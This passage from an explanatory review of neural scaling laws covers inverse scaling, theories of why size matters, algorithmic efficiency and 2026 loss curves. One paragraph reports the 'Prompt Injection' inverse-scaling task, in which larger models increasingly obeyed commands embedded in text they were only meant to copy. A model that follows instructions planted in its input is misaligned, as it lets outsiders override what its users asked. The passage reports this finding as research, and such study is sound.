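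In one winning task, Memo Trap, the prompt is a request for a quote ending in "heavy", followed by the opening "Absence makes the heart grow". Larger models were more likely to finish with "fonder" because they had memorized the saying better. In another, contestants inserted "not" into ordinary quiz questions, turning one, for example, into a question about what a beagle is not a type of. Small models answered roughly at random, while larger ones chose "dog" with high confidence. McKenzie and colleagues call answering the question without the "not" a distractor task, an easier problem that a model learns to solve before it can solve the real one.

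The clearest decline in the contest was on a task where models had to judge whether a logical conclusion was valid. Accuracy fell from nearly 100% in small models to nearly zero in large ones. This is also the least convincing decline, because the correct answer was always "Yes", so a small model could get full marks by saying yes to everything without following the argument.

If a model fails because it has learned only the easier problem, a still larger model might learn the real one. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that as PaLM models grew larger, their scores on six of the eleven tasks fell and then recovered. The largest PaLM model used about five times as much training compute as Chinchilla. With one solved example in the prompt, the decline disappeared or reversed on all eleven tasks. Recovery was incomplete on the beagle questions and the logic task, where the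 largest PaLM model still did worse than the smallest.

Performance could also improve with scale and then decline. In a task called Prompt Injection, models had to copy a sentence without obeying any command inside it. They improved up to about 10²¹ operations of training compute, then got worse as they became better at following instructions, including the ones they were supposed to ignore.

GPT-4 was almost perfect on the logic task but scored below chance on Memo Trap, where it did worse than every GPT-3 model. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 questions in standard benchmarks on which larger models from newer families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral) also do worse than smaller ones. On these questions, Llama models with 2 to 13 billion parameters scored 48 to 68%, while those with 70 to 405 billion scored 41 to 54%.

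The size of that gap means little by itself, because the questions were chosen for showing one. In any large benchmark, some questions will favour small models by luck. The affected share ranged from 3.9% of the science and mathematics questions in MMLU to 11.3% of those in BoolQ, a reading test, so larger models may well be better overall. The ranking also reversed when the models had to answer briefly, which suggests that long-winded answers caused the gap more than missing ability did.

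### Whether size only makes models more reliable

In *larger language models may disappoint you*, drafted before most of this research, the blogger nostalgebraist (nost, 2021) offered a more modest explanation of what size does. Nost accepted that loss would keep falling and that perfect prediction of text would require great intelligence, but questioned whether any affordable increase in size would make models noticeably smarter. According to nost, most of the advance had already happened in small models such as the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, and enlarging them mostly served to "de-noise" abilities they already had. A bigger model would write sensibly for longer before contradicting itself, but its mistakes would be just as senseless.

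The objection rests partly on a fault in few-shot tests, which measure both whether a model can do a task and whether it can tell which task the prompt is asking for. For example, GPT-3's score for translating Romanian into English, on a standard scale, was 19.9 with no example and 38.6 with one. A single example can't teach a model Romanian, so it probably helped by showing what the task was. nost describes experiments on French in which another writer, janus, found that the model often failed without examples because it produced something other than a translation, such as a blank line or more French. Larger models are better at inferring the task from the prompt, and few-shot scores don't separate this from skill at the task itself.

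Another part of the argument compares GPT-3 with BERT, which is about 500 times smaller. After further training on each task, the large version of BERT averaged 69.0 on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tests, against 71.8 for GPT-3 with 32 examples per task. The comparison is unequal because BERT learned from many more examples, though nost replies that such training mostly brings out what a model already knows. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reviews a related conclusion by Lu and colleagues, who argued that supposedly emergent abilities come from a combination of learning from the prompt, memory and knowledge of language.

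Much of the later evidence fits this view. General knowledge and pronoun resolution improved gradually across the GPT-3 family. The Qwen2.5 copies that scored near zero on MMLU failed to give answers in the right form, which the larger model did more reliably. But a one-layer network that never generalises to longer sums has no weak ability that extra size could strengthen. Seven of the eight GPT-3 models also scored at chance on ANLI. The post named GPT-3's arithmetic as an exception, and nost later added a note about BIG-Bench tasks that improved suddenly at around 100 billion parameters. By the time of publication, nost no longer fully endorsed all of the post's claims.

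Even where nost is right, reliability matters more than the word "de-noise" suggests. If a task has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it, a smaller model that can do every step but gets each one right only 99% of the time finishes about 37% of attempts. A larger model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time finishes about 90%.

The post also predicted that larger models would stay weak at abstract reasoning and that increasing their size would achieve little. The prediction was wrong about language models as a whole, which have become very strong at reasoning, but it is less clear how much of this is due to size. Li's comparison of open models found large gains on science questions among models of the same size, so other methods account for much of the improvement.

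### Forecasting scores from smaller models

After looking at graphs of GPT-3's results, Branwen guessed in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that many benchmarks, including WinoGrande, "would fall by 10t parameters". GPT-3's score on WinoGrande rose by about 8.7 points for every tenfold increase in size between 1.3 billion and 175 billion parameters. Extending that line to 10 trillion gives 93%, just short of the human score of 94%, so the guess was a fair reading of the data.

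No company has disclosed a model of that size, but GPT-4 can be used to check the line at a smaller size. OpenAI's technical report gives its WinoGrande score as 87.5%. If GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion parameters, the line predicts 86.5%. The close match is probably partly coincidence, because GPT-4 differed from GPT-3 in more than size. Smaller models could also do well on the test after training on WinoGrande itself. By 2020, a version of T5, a family whose largest model has 11 billion parameters, had reached 84.6% this way.

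This sort of extrapolation works for tasks that improve gradually. It would have failed on two-digit addition, where the scores of the six smallest GPT-3 models were almost no help in predicting the next model's score. Wei and colleagues found on their six BIG-Bench tasks that measuring the loss on correct answers can reveal progress earlier, but it did not let them predict the model size at which accuracy would rise. On several tasks with U-shaped results, extrapolating from models smaller than the largest PaLM would have got even the direction of change wrong.

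Zhao and colleagues argue that forecasters need to predict both the probability that a training run learns the skill and how well a successful run performs. In their experiments, both changed fairly smoothly with model size, even where the results of single runs jumped. Estimating the probability takes many runs at each size, which is practical for small networks but not for the largest models. Even with an accurate estimate of that probability, a laboratory that trains one very large model could be surprised by the result.

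## Theories of why size should matter

A fitted scaling law describes the models used in the fit, but it doesn't explain why the next tenfold increase in size should follow the same curve. Theorists have tried to explain this by working out how a network uses extra parameters when it has plenty of training text.

### Finer approximation

One explanation comes from geometry. Two numbers are enough to locate a point on a crumpled sheet of paper, even though the sheet sits in a three-dimensional room. The sheet is an example of a manifold, and its intrinsic dimension, d, is two. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, suppose that a trained network maps its inputs, which may have thousands of dimensions, onto a manifold with far fewer, then divides that manifold into small regions and makes a simple prediction in each.

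If each region has side s, covering the manifold takes about s^−d regions, so with N parameters the side is roughly N^(−1/d). Many networks in effect fit a flat piece to each region, and the error of a flat piece on a smooth surface shrinks as s². The loss depends on the square of that error, which gives:

L(N) − L∞ ∝ N^(−4/d)

Here L∞ is the floor of the loss curve. On a two-dimensional manifold, four times as many parameters would halve the side of every region and cut the loss above that floor to a sixteenth of its value. In 20 dimensions, the same reduction would take a million times as many parameters.

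Sharma and Kaplan tested this on artificial data, where they could choose the dimension. They generated the data with a random "teacher" network that used between 2 and 19 inputs, and trained "student" networks of many sizes to imitate it. They measured d separately, from the distances between neighbouring points in a student's last hidden layer, and it closely matched 4 divided by the fitted exponent. They also added up the outputs of several unrelated three-input teachers. As predicted, the measured dimension rose to about the sum of the teachers' dimensions, but the exponent stayed close to that of one teacher, because a student can learn each part separately.

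The results on real data are weaker. Sharma and Kaplan found good agreement for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extends the argument from model size to the amount of data, and describes the relationship on ordinary image sets as "less clear". For language, Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 implies about 53 dimensions, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 in a small GPT-2. This does not refute the theory, which treats 4/d as the lowest possible exponent and allows faster improvement when the data has a simple structure. However, Sharma and Kaplan expected the exponent to equal 4/d in typical cases. They also measured only about 7 dimensions within a single passage, so text may not have one intrinsic dimension.

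The mismatch is probably worse than it looked in 2020. The theory concerns the loss above the floor, but Kaplan's curve has no floor. The corrected Chinchilla law includes one, and its size exponent of about 0.35 implies only 11 or 12 dimensions. The theory allows any exponent above 0.044, the value for 90 dimensions, so it does little to predict the actual exponent.

### Skills learned in order of frequency

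In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that a network's knowledge consists of separate pieces, called quanta. Each is a fact or a skill, such as continuing a numbered list, that a model has either learned or not. Some quanta are useful far more often than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first.

If the k-th most common skill helps with a share of the text proportional to k^−(α+1), then the share that needs skills beyond the n most common falls as n^−α. A model that has learned only those n skills still does badly on that text. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the parameter count N, and the loss above the floor falls as N^−α. The smooth loss curve is then an average over a huge number of small jumps, each from learning one skill.

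Michaud and colleagues built a dataset with this structure from 500 small puzzles. Each puzzle required the network to determine whether the number of ones in three particular positions of a 100-digit string was odd or even. A label in the input identified the puzzle. The puzzles' frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4, so some appeared far more often than others. Larger networks solved more puzzles, roughly in order of frequency. Each puzzle had a threshold size below which networks failed and above which they succeeded, but the average loss still fell roughly as the theory predicts.

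This shows that the mechanism can produce a scaling law, but not that it does so in language. To look for skills in a real model, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model (from an open family by EleutherAI) predicted well and grouped those for which training would adjust the parameters in similar ways. Many of the groups made sense, including one for continuing a sequence of numbers. The theory also predicts how quickly group sizes should fall from largest to smallest. The Pythia models' loss had an exponent of 0.083, excluding the largest model because it did not fit the trend, so the slope of this decline should have been about −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. That is compatible with the prediction, but equally compatible with the −1.35 that Chinchilla's exponent would imply.

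The data exponent allows a sharper test. A skill needs a minimum number of examples in the training text, so by the same reasoning the data exponent should be α/(α + 1). That is always smaller than the size exponent, but in most measurements the data exponent is larger.

| Scaling law | Size exponent | Data exponent the theory predicts | Fitted data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.103 |
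| Chinchilla, as published | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Chinchilla, corrected | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports a similar problem with training time, where the theory usually predicts slower improvement than researchers observe. One likely reason is that the theory treats parameters only as storage. Larger networks also learn more from each example, as Michaud and colleagues acknowledge.

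The theory offers an explanation of emergent abilities. A task that depends on a single skill should improve suddenly at the size where models acquire that skill, and a task that depends on many should improve gradually. Michaud and colleagues followed individual tokens across the Pythia family and found that some improved suddenly, but most improved at several sizes. Those tokens could depend on many skills, but that explanation would fit almost any curve. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) partly drops this assumption. It proposes a single model that includes the skill and manifold theories as special cases, and in which networks learn many skills gradually at the same time.

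### Too many concepts for the width

The most significant recent theory concerns a network's width, which is how many numbers each layer passes to the next. A network with a width of only a few thousand has to represent more than 50,000 tokens and many more concepts. It can't give each one a direction at right angles to all the others, so it uses directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition. Whenever one concept is active, the overlaps add a little noise to the rest.

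Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied a small network that had to compress a long list of features into m numbers and then recover it. When they forced the network to keep only the most common features, the loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did, much as in the skill theory. When they let it keep all the features, the loss fell as 1/m for a wide range of frequencies. This is because when many directions spread out as evenly as they can in m dimensions, the square of the typical overlap between them is about 1/m.

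Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models with between about 100 million and 70 billion parameters. Overlaps in the models' output layers shrank roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width, and the size-dependent part of the loss fell as m^−0.91, with an error of 0.04. In the Chinchilla models, the parameter count grew roughly as width to the power 2.5, so a size exponent of 0.35 corresponds to a width exponent of 0.88. These results fit Liu and colleagues' theory much more closely than results for language fit the manifold theory.

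So far, the evidence is only that the exponents match. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, points out that measurements at the output layer do not identify what drives the loss elsewhere in the network. Bahri and colleagues derived a 1/width law from a different cause, random variation between networks that are very large for their data. Liu and colleagues also have no theory for the loss from having too few layers. They assume it shrinks at about the same rate as the loss from limited width, because developers increase depth and width together. A more convincing experiment would change the overlaps while holding width constant and measure the loss.

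### Whether the trend should continue

The manifold theory gives a reason to expect a long trend. If language has 53 dimensions, halving the side of each region takes 2⁵³, or about 9 quadrillion, times as many parameters. The 24,000-fold growth from GPT-1 to Kimi K3 would have made the regions only about 1.2 times narrower, and so small a change would probably not break the pattern. With the 11 or 12 dimensions that Chinchilla's exponent implies, the regions would be 2.4 times narrower, which makes the argument weaker but still reasonable.

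Sharma and Kaplan say the trend must end when the network runs out of data and begins to overfit, or when the loss reaches its floor. They add a more speculative possibility, based on how a sheet of paper looks two-dimensional until it is divided into regions smaller than its thickness. If language has similarly thin directions, the loss would keep falling beyond some network size, but more slowly, and no one could have predicted the slowdown from the earlier curve.

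In the skill theory, the trend continues as long as there are more skills to learn and their frequencies follow the same power law. Nobody has measured the frequencies of skills that no model has learned, so a forecaster using the theory has to assume much of what they want to find out. With the Pythia exponent, the theory suggests that a skill a thousand times rarer than the rarest one a model has learned would require a model about 590 times larger.

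Liu and colleagues are the most pessimistic about size. Under their law, doubling the width halves the loss due to overlaps but takes nearly six times as many parameters. They suggest that this kind of scaling is reaching its limits because it is inefficient, and that better training could give smaller models the same benefit. They note that beyond 70 billion parameters developers have mostly added layers, which their theory doesn't cover.

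None of these theories derived the exponent for a large language model from the text alone. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) did so for the data exponent, but not for the size exponent. Its formula uses how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance and how much each additional token of context helps prediction. The formula gives data exponents of 0.185 for a set of simple stories and 0.141 for Wikipedia articles, and the exponents measured in small transformers trained on those texts agreed within the margin of error. The tests covered dependencies across a few dozen tokens, but current models read passages thousands of times longer.

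If the exponent does come from the text, a better architecture would lower the loss at every size without making the curve steeper. That would favour the strong scaling hypothesis, since researchers could not get faster returns by improving the architecture. But Cagnetta and colleagues allow that undiscovered designs may have better exponents, because a different kind of network already outperforms transformers on some artificial languages. Researchers also disagree about the role of the text. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, derive a power law in width from the uneven frequencies of words, while *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports power laws even for artificial data without any such pattern.

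### The universal law of robustness

All these theories concern average loss. Another theorem gives a separate reason for size to matter, and it bears on Branwen's forecast that larger networks would be harder to trick. Sébastien Bubeck of Microsoft Research and Mark Sellke of Stanford University presented it in December 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, according to Quanta Magazine (2022).

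Fitting n examples exactly takes about n parameters, much as n equations can determine n unknowns. Bubeck and Sellke asked how many parameters a network needs to fit the examples smoothly. The usual measure of smoothness is the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number K for which

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ K × |x − y|

holds for every pair of inputs x and y, where f is the function that the network computes. If K is 1, moving the input by 0.01 changes the output by at most 0.01. If K is 28, the output can change by 0.28, so an attacker may need a much smaller alteration to flip an answer. For n noisy examples with d dimensions each, Bubeck and Sellke proved that a network with p parameters must have

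K ≥ about √(nd/p)

so K can be near 1 only if p is at least about n × d.

The proof uses a counting argument. In many dimensions, a smooth function has nearly the same value for almost all inputs, so any one smooth function is extremely unlikely to match the random errors in n labels. The probability is about e^(−nd/K²), ignoring constants. A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions. For one of them to match the errors, p must be at least about nd/K², and rearranging this gives the bound.

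For a set of 60,000 images with 784 pixels each, the size of the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, n × d is about 47 million. The table leaves out constant and logarithmic factors.

| Parameters | Lowest possible Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|
| 60,000 | 28 |
| 1 million | 6.9 |
| 10 million | 2.2 |
| 47 million | 1.0 |

A network with 60,000 parameters could memorise the images, but not smoothly. The estimate of 47 million parameters for smooth memorisation is probably too high, because neighbouring pixels are closely related and the images vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways. If the effective dimension were 20, for example, 1.2 million parameters would be enough.

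The theorem applies only when the labels contain noise and the network fits them more closely than the noise warrants, since a small network that ignores the noise can be perfectly smooth. The network's output must also change smoothly as its parameters change, and the parameters can't be enormous. The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, the property that makes smooth functions nearly constant in high dimensions. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have this property, but real data may not. For arbitrary data, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves only the weaker bound √(n/p), which leaves open whether about n parameters are enough. Bubeck and Sellke's proof also uses squared error, but *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes later work by Das and colleagues that extends such results to the losses commonly used for classification.

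Even when all its conditions hold, the theorem shows only that a smooth fit requires a large network. It does not show that training a large network will find one, and ordinary training rewards correct answers on the examples, not smoothness between them.

Applying the theorem to text is harder still. An attacker can brighten a pixel by 1%, but replacing a token moves the input by a fixed jump, and a low Lipschitz constant offers little protection if that jump is large. Nobody has established that text satisfies isoperimetry, and it is unclear what to use for d. Taking GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens as n and its width of 12,288 as d would give 3.7 quadrillion parameters, 21,000 times its actual size. But GPT-3 has fewer parameters than training tokens and does not fit its training text exactly, so it does not meet the theorem's central condition.

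The theorem better fits a language model that developers train further on a small labelled dataset, to filter spam, for example. With 20,000 emails and 1,000 numbers to represent each one, n × d is 20 million. Even GPT-1 had nearly six times that many parameters, so the theorem gives little reason to expect a filter with 10 billion parameters to be more robust than one with 1 billion.

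## Comparing model generations: size against data, methods and further training

The theories describe networks that differ only in size, but a company building a new generation of models usually changes the training text, the architecture and the post-training as well. A reader commenting on tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* adds that post-training has become more effective and perhaps more focused on the tests used to compare generations. Outsiders can rarely check this, because companies seldom release their base models, the versions after pretraining but before post-training.

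### Converting better methods into compute

Researchers usually handle the problem by measuring everything in training compute. If last year's methods needed 3 × 10²⁴ operations to reach some result and this year's need 10²⁴, methods have become three times as efficient. This is called algorithmic efficiency, though the term normally covers better training data as well as better algorithms.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated it for pretraining by adding time to a formula like Chinchilla's:

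L = E + A / (N × e^(gt))^α + B / (D × e^(ht))^β

Here t is the year, and g and h are the rates at which better methods raise the effective number of parameters and tokens. A parameter in a 2023 model therefore counts for several in a 2012 model. They fitted the formula to over 200 results on two standard collections of text and found that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. This means compute efficiency grew by a factor of about 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. They still concluded that growth in compute had contributed more to the fall in loss than better methods had.

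The formula assumes that an improvement in method gives the same gain at every scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) showed that this is badly wrong for the most important improvement of the period. They started from an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, equivalent to halving the compute needed for the same performance about every nine months. They then removed individual innovations from small models to measure each one's contribution. Together these explained less than a tenfold gain. Innovations they knew only from other papers added less than another tenfold, which left at least 99.5% of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

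They found most of it when they trained LSTMs, the older type of network, and transformers at several scales. The transformers' loss fell faster as compute grew. As a made-up example, suppose that two designs perform equally well at some small amount of compute, and that as compute C grows from there, the reducible part of the loss falls as C^−0.05 for the old design and C^−0.06 for the new one. When the new design gets a thousand times more compute, the old one needs about 4 times as many operations to reach the same loss. At a million times more, it needs about 16 times as many. The new design's measured advantage has quadrupled between those two scales, although the design itself hasn't changed. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 6,930-fold gain in this way, most of it from the switch to transformers.

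Progress for small models should then have been much slower, and a retraining experiment suggests that it was. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a public training recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models with combinations of them. Because the training text varied, they compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss. With 10¹⁹ operations, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total gain is about 44 times in six years, or 1.9 times a year. At the 2024 study's central rate, the six-year gain would have been 512 times.

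The experiment used about 30,000 times less compute than GPT-3, so it could easily have missed improvements that appear only in large runs. Its result about data still weakens the case for crediting the progress of those years to scale. The newer collections did better with the same compute because people had scraped, extracted and filtered the text better. The scaling hypothesis includes data, but it has mostly been a claim about the amount of data.

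Efficiency gains that depend on scale also make it hard to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a company that trains one model with 10²⁵ operations and the next, using new methods, with 3 × 10²⁵. If the old methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, the new methods appear 3.3 times as efficient. But at the old budget of 10²⁵, the new methods might match only what the old ones achieve with 2.5 × 10²⁵, a gain of 2.5 times. The rest of the 3.3-fold gain exists only because the budget grew.

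This is more favorable to the scaling hypothesis than a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms first suggests. Branwen's strong form of the hypothesis always allowed for one big discovery, an architecture that scales, and the transformer fits that description well. A long series of separate inventions, each bringing large gains at any model size, would count against the strong form. Gundlach and colleagues looked for such inventions and found fairly little, at least in pretraining up to 2023.

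### Efficiency measured by ability

Loss on old collections of text can't register what post-training does. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured progress in ability instead. Their difficulty was that any one benchmark is useful for only a few years, since early models score near zero on it and later ones near 100%. They therefore combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, by fitting

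score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 has 2.51, so on a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 1 they would score 44% and 62%. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version as the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI.

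By this measure, the training compute needed for a given capability has fallen about sixfold a year. That is twice the central estimate from 2024 and slightly above the top of its range, which makes sense because the index reflects gains from post-training and the older method did not. The sixfold figure is also more loosely defined, because it includes anything that raises scores without adding training compute, such as training data chosen to resemble the tests.

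A single capability score also hides some specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that the scores fitted benchmark results well overall, but Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on a test involving images. A company that concentrates on skills the benchmarks happen to cover will look more efficient than one that doesn't.

### The densing law

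Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) measured similar progress in terms of parameter counts. Their *Densing Law of LLMs* defines a model's capability density as its effective size divided by its actual size, where the effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to score equally well. A 2-billion-parameter model that matches a 6-billion-parameter reference has a density of 3. Among open models, the highest density doubled roughly every three and a half months. At that rate, a score that requires 70 billion parameters would require about 6.5 billion a year later.

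The densing law describes reasoning benchmarks much better than it describes knowledge. It doesn't hold for rare facts, and Li treated the lack of progress there as a refutation of the law as a general rule. If the law did hold for ability in general, the parameter count would be close to useless as a measure of progress.

Some kinds of scaling also raise density even when methods have not improved. Measured against compute-optimal references, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens would have a density of about 4 from the extra text alone. Developers of small models did greatly lengthen their training runs in the years the law covers. The trend also follows the best model at each date, and training on many benchmark-like questions gives a small model a good chance of being that model. The densing law is therefore good evidence that a given benchmark score now requires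 fewer parameters, but poor evidence that it requires less scale in the wider sense, which includes training data and compute.

### The loss curves of 2026

Pachocki published OpenAI's losses to support a proposal that laboratories agree on limits, based partly on loss, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan replied that loss alone would make a poor limit.

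OpenAI calls its figure log-perplexity, which *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) identifies as ordinary pretraining loss in nats. A loss of 0.904 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 40%, and a loss of 0.761 means 47%.

机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) lists values from the charts, along with scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The last column gives the capability estimates from 2025 where they exist.

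| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Estimate by Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 1.77 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 2.28 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 2.09 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 2.51 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 1.81 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 1.97 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 2.22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 | |
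| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 | |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 | |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 | |
| Anthropic's unreleased model of November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 | |

Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each laboratory measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable. If the raw losses were compared directly, every Claude model would appear to predict text far better than GPT-6.2 Astra, even Claude 1, from March 2023, which has a loss of 0.313. The index scores are closer to a common scale, but Anthropic ran its own models at their best internal settings and OpenAI's at public settings.

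GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A limit on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3, which was one of Kaplan's main points. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports the same scores. The comparison doesn't depend on Anthropic's choice of tests, since the estimates from 2025 also rank o3 above GPT-4.5.

The Sonnets are an even clearer example. Their losses are equal to three decimal places, yet the score rose 10.5 points from the first to the last. Anthropic may have used one base model for all three, or different ones that were equally good at prediction. In both cases, almost all of the improvement must have come from training done after pretraining or from letting the model reason for longer when answering. The estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the last column, for example, is for a version that could write up to 64,000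 tokens of reasoning.

AI Futures' *Making sense of OpenAI's models* gives as its best guess that OpenAI takes a base model such as GPT-4o and trains it to reason, using examples of good answers and reinforcement learning on problems that a computer can mark. The nearly identical losses of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 support this. From GPT-4o to o3, the loss fell by 0.002 while the score rose by 22 points.

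These pairs contradict the ability claim if it means that loss determines ability. A weaker version, that lower loss helps when post-training is similar, still fits the evidence. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points above GPT-4o without reasoning training, and the best Claude models of 2026 also have the lowest losses. An exception is an unreleased Anthropic model from August 2026, which had a lower loss (0.238) than Opus 5.5 but also a lower score (175.8), perhaps because Anthropic had not finished post-training it.

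### Whether GPT-4.5 was a failure of scaling

GPT-4.5 is the closest thing to a public test of what happens when a leading company mainly scales up pretraining. Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* includes notes by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who said the model used ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. Karpathy thought the improvement was limited for that much more compute. Lockwood called the model "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws" in *GPT 4.5*.

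The scaling laws didn't predict a larger improvement. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, ten times the compute removes about a third of the gap between a model's loss and the floor, which for a model like Chinchilla would be 0.05 nats. *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI's loss has since fallen to 0.876, a drop of 0.034. That is about the size one would expect, though this is only a rough check because the floor for OpenAI's test text is unknown. TBPN Digest's *Pre-training isn't dead* (2025) summarises an analysis that found that the benchmark scores were also close to a straight line in the logarithm of compute, some slightly above it and some slightly below.

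Karpathy recalled a similar experience with GPT-4, at a hackathon where people looked for prompts on which it beat GPT-3.5. They found some, but striking examples were hard to find. People who called GPT-4.5 a failure were comparing it with o1, which had appeared a few months earlier and gained more from a method that was still new. That comparison is fair for a company deciding what to build next, but it does not show that the scaling law stopped holding.

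OpenAI has not said how much compute it used for o3's reasoning training, so nobody outside the company can say which of the two routes added more capability per unit of compute.

### Why losses fell faster in 2026

OpenAI's loss barely changed for almost three years after GPT-4. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on the chart and concludes that OpenAI's progress between the two came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, with GPT-4.5 the exception. The sevenfold acceleration that Cotra and Denain measured began in early 2026.

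gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes an unexciting explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem, around March 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research and a large stock of unused computing power together. If this is right, much of the fall is ordinary scaling that arrived late. It would also mean that OpenAI relied on post-training in 2024 and 2025 partly because its attempts at larger pretraining runs weren't working, and not because it had found that size no longer helped.

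The measurement may explain some of the acceleration. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the acceleration partly reflects extra code in the training data, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. thezvi also mentions the worry that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens put more text into each prediction, which can raise the loss per token even if the model has improved.

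Developers could also change the loss without making models better or worse. According to 机器之心, one of Kaplan's examples is changing how the learning rate declines at the end of pretraining. Reinforcement learning can later make up the difference.

Capability gains did not speed up nearly as much as the improvement in loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a tentative explanation from METR, where Cotra and Denain work, that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model might predict the next token better but gain little from this over a long piece of reasoning. Another possibility is that the pace of progress stayed similar while its source changed, with post-training supplying most of it in 2024 and 2025 and pretraining catching up in 2026.

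The capability trend had already changed once, in the second half of 2024, when reasoning models appeared. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), nostalgebraist points out that the best ECI scores then began to rise about twice as fast. Nearly all of the acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's scores accelerated by a similar factor about a year later, and nostalgebraist suspects that this too came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. The data are sparse, but a general trend in model size does not easily explain why two companies sped up at different times.

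Open-weight models allow a more direct estimate, because anyone can measure the loss of their base models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov did this for 19 reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI from its release date and the loss of its base model. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open-weight scores rose by 13.3. About half of the progress (35 to 75%) would therefore have happened without any reduction in loss. The result was similar for web text, code and a mixture of other text, which slightly weakens Ord's objection.

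The other half came with better base models. Size is only one of the things that make a base model better, so Ivanov's estimate is an upper limit on what larger models contributed through lower loss. The estimate covers only 18 months, and Ivanov thinks it may not apply to closed models.

### Whether further training counts as scaling

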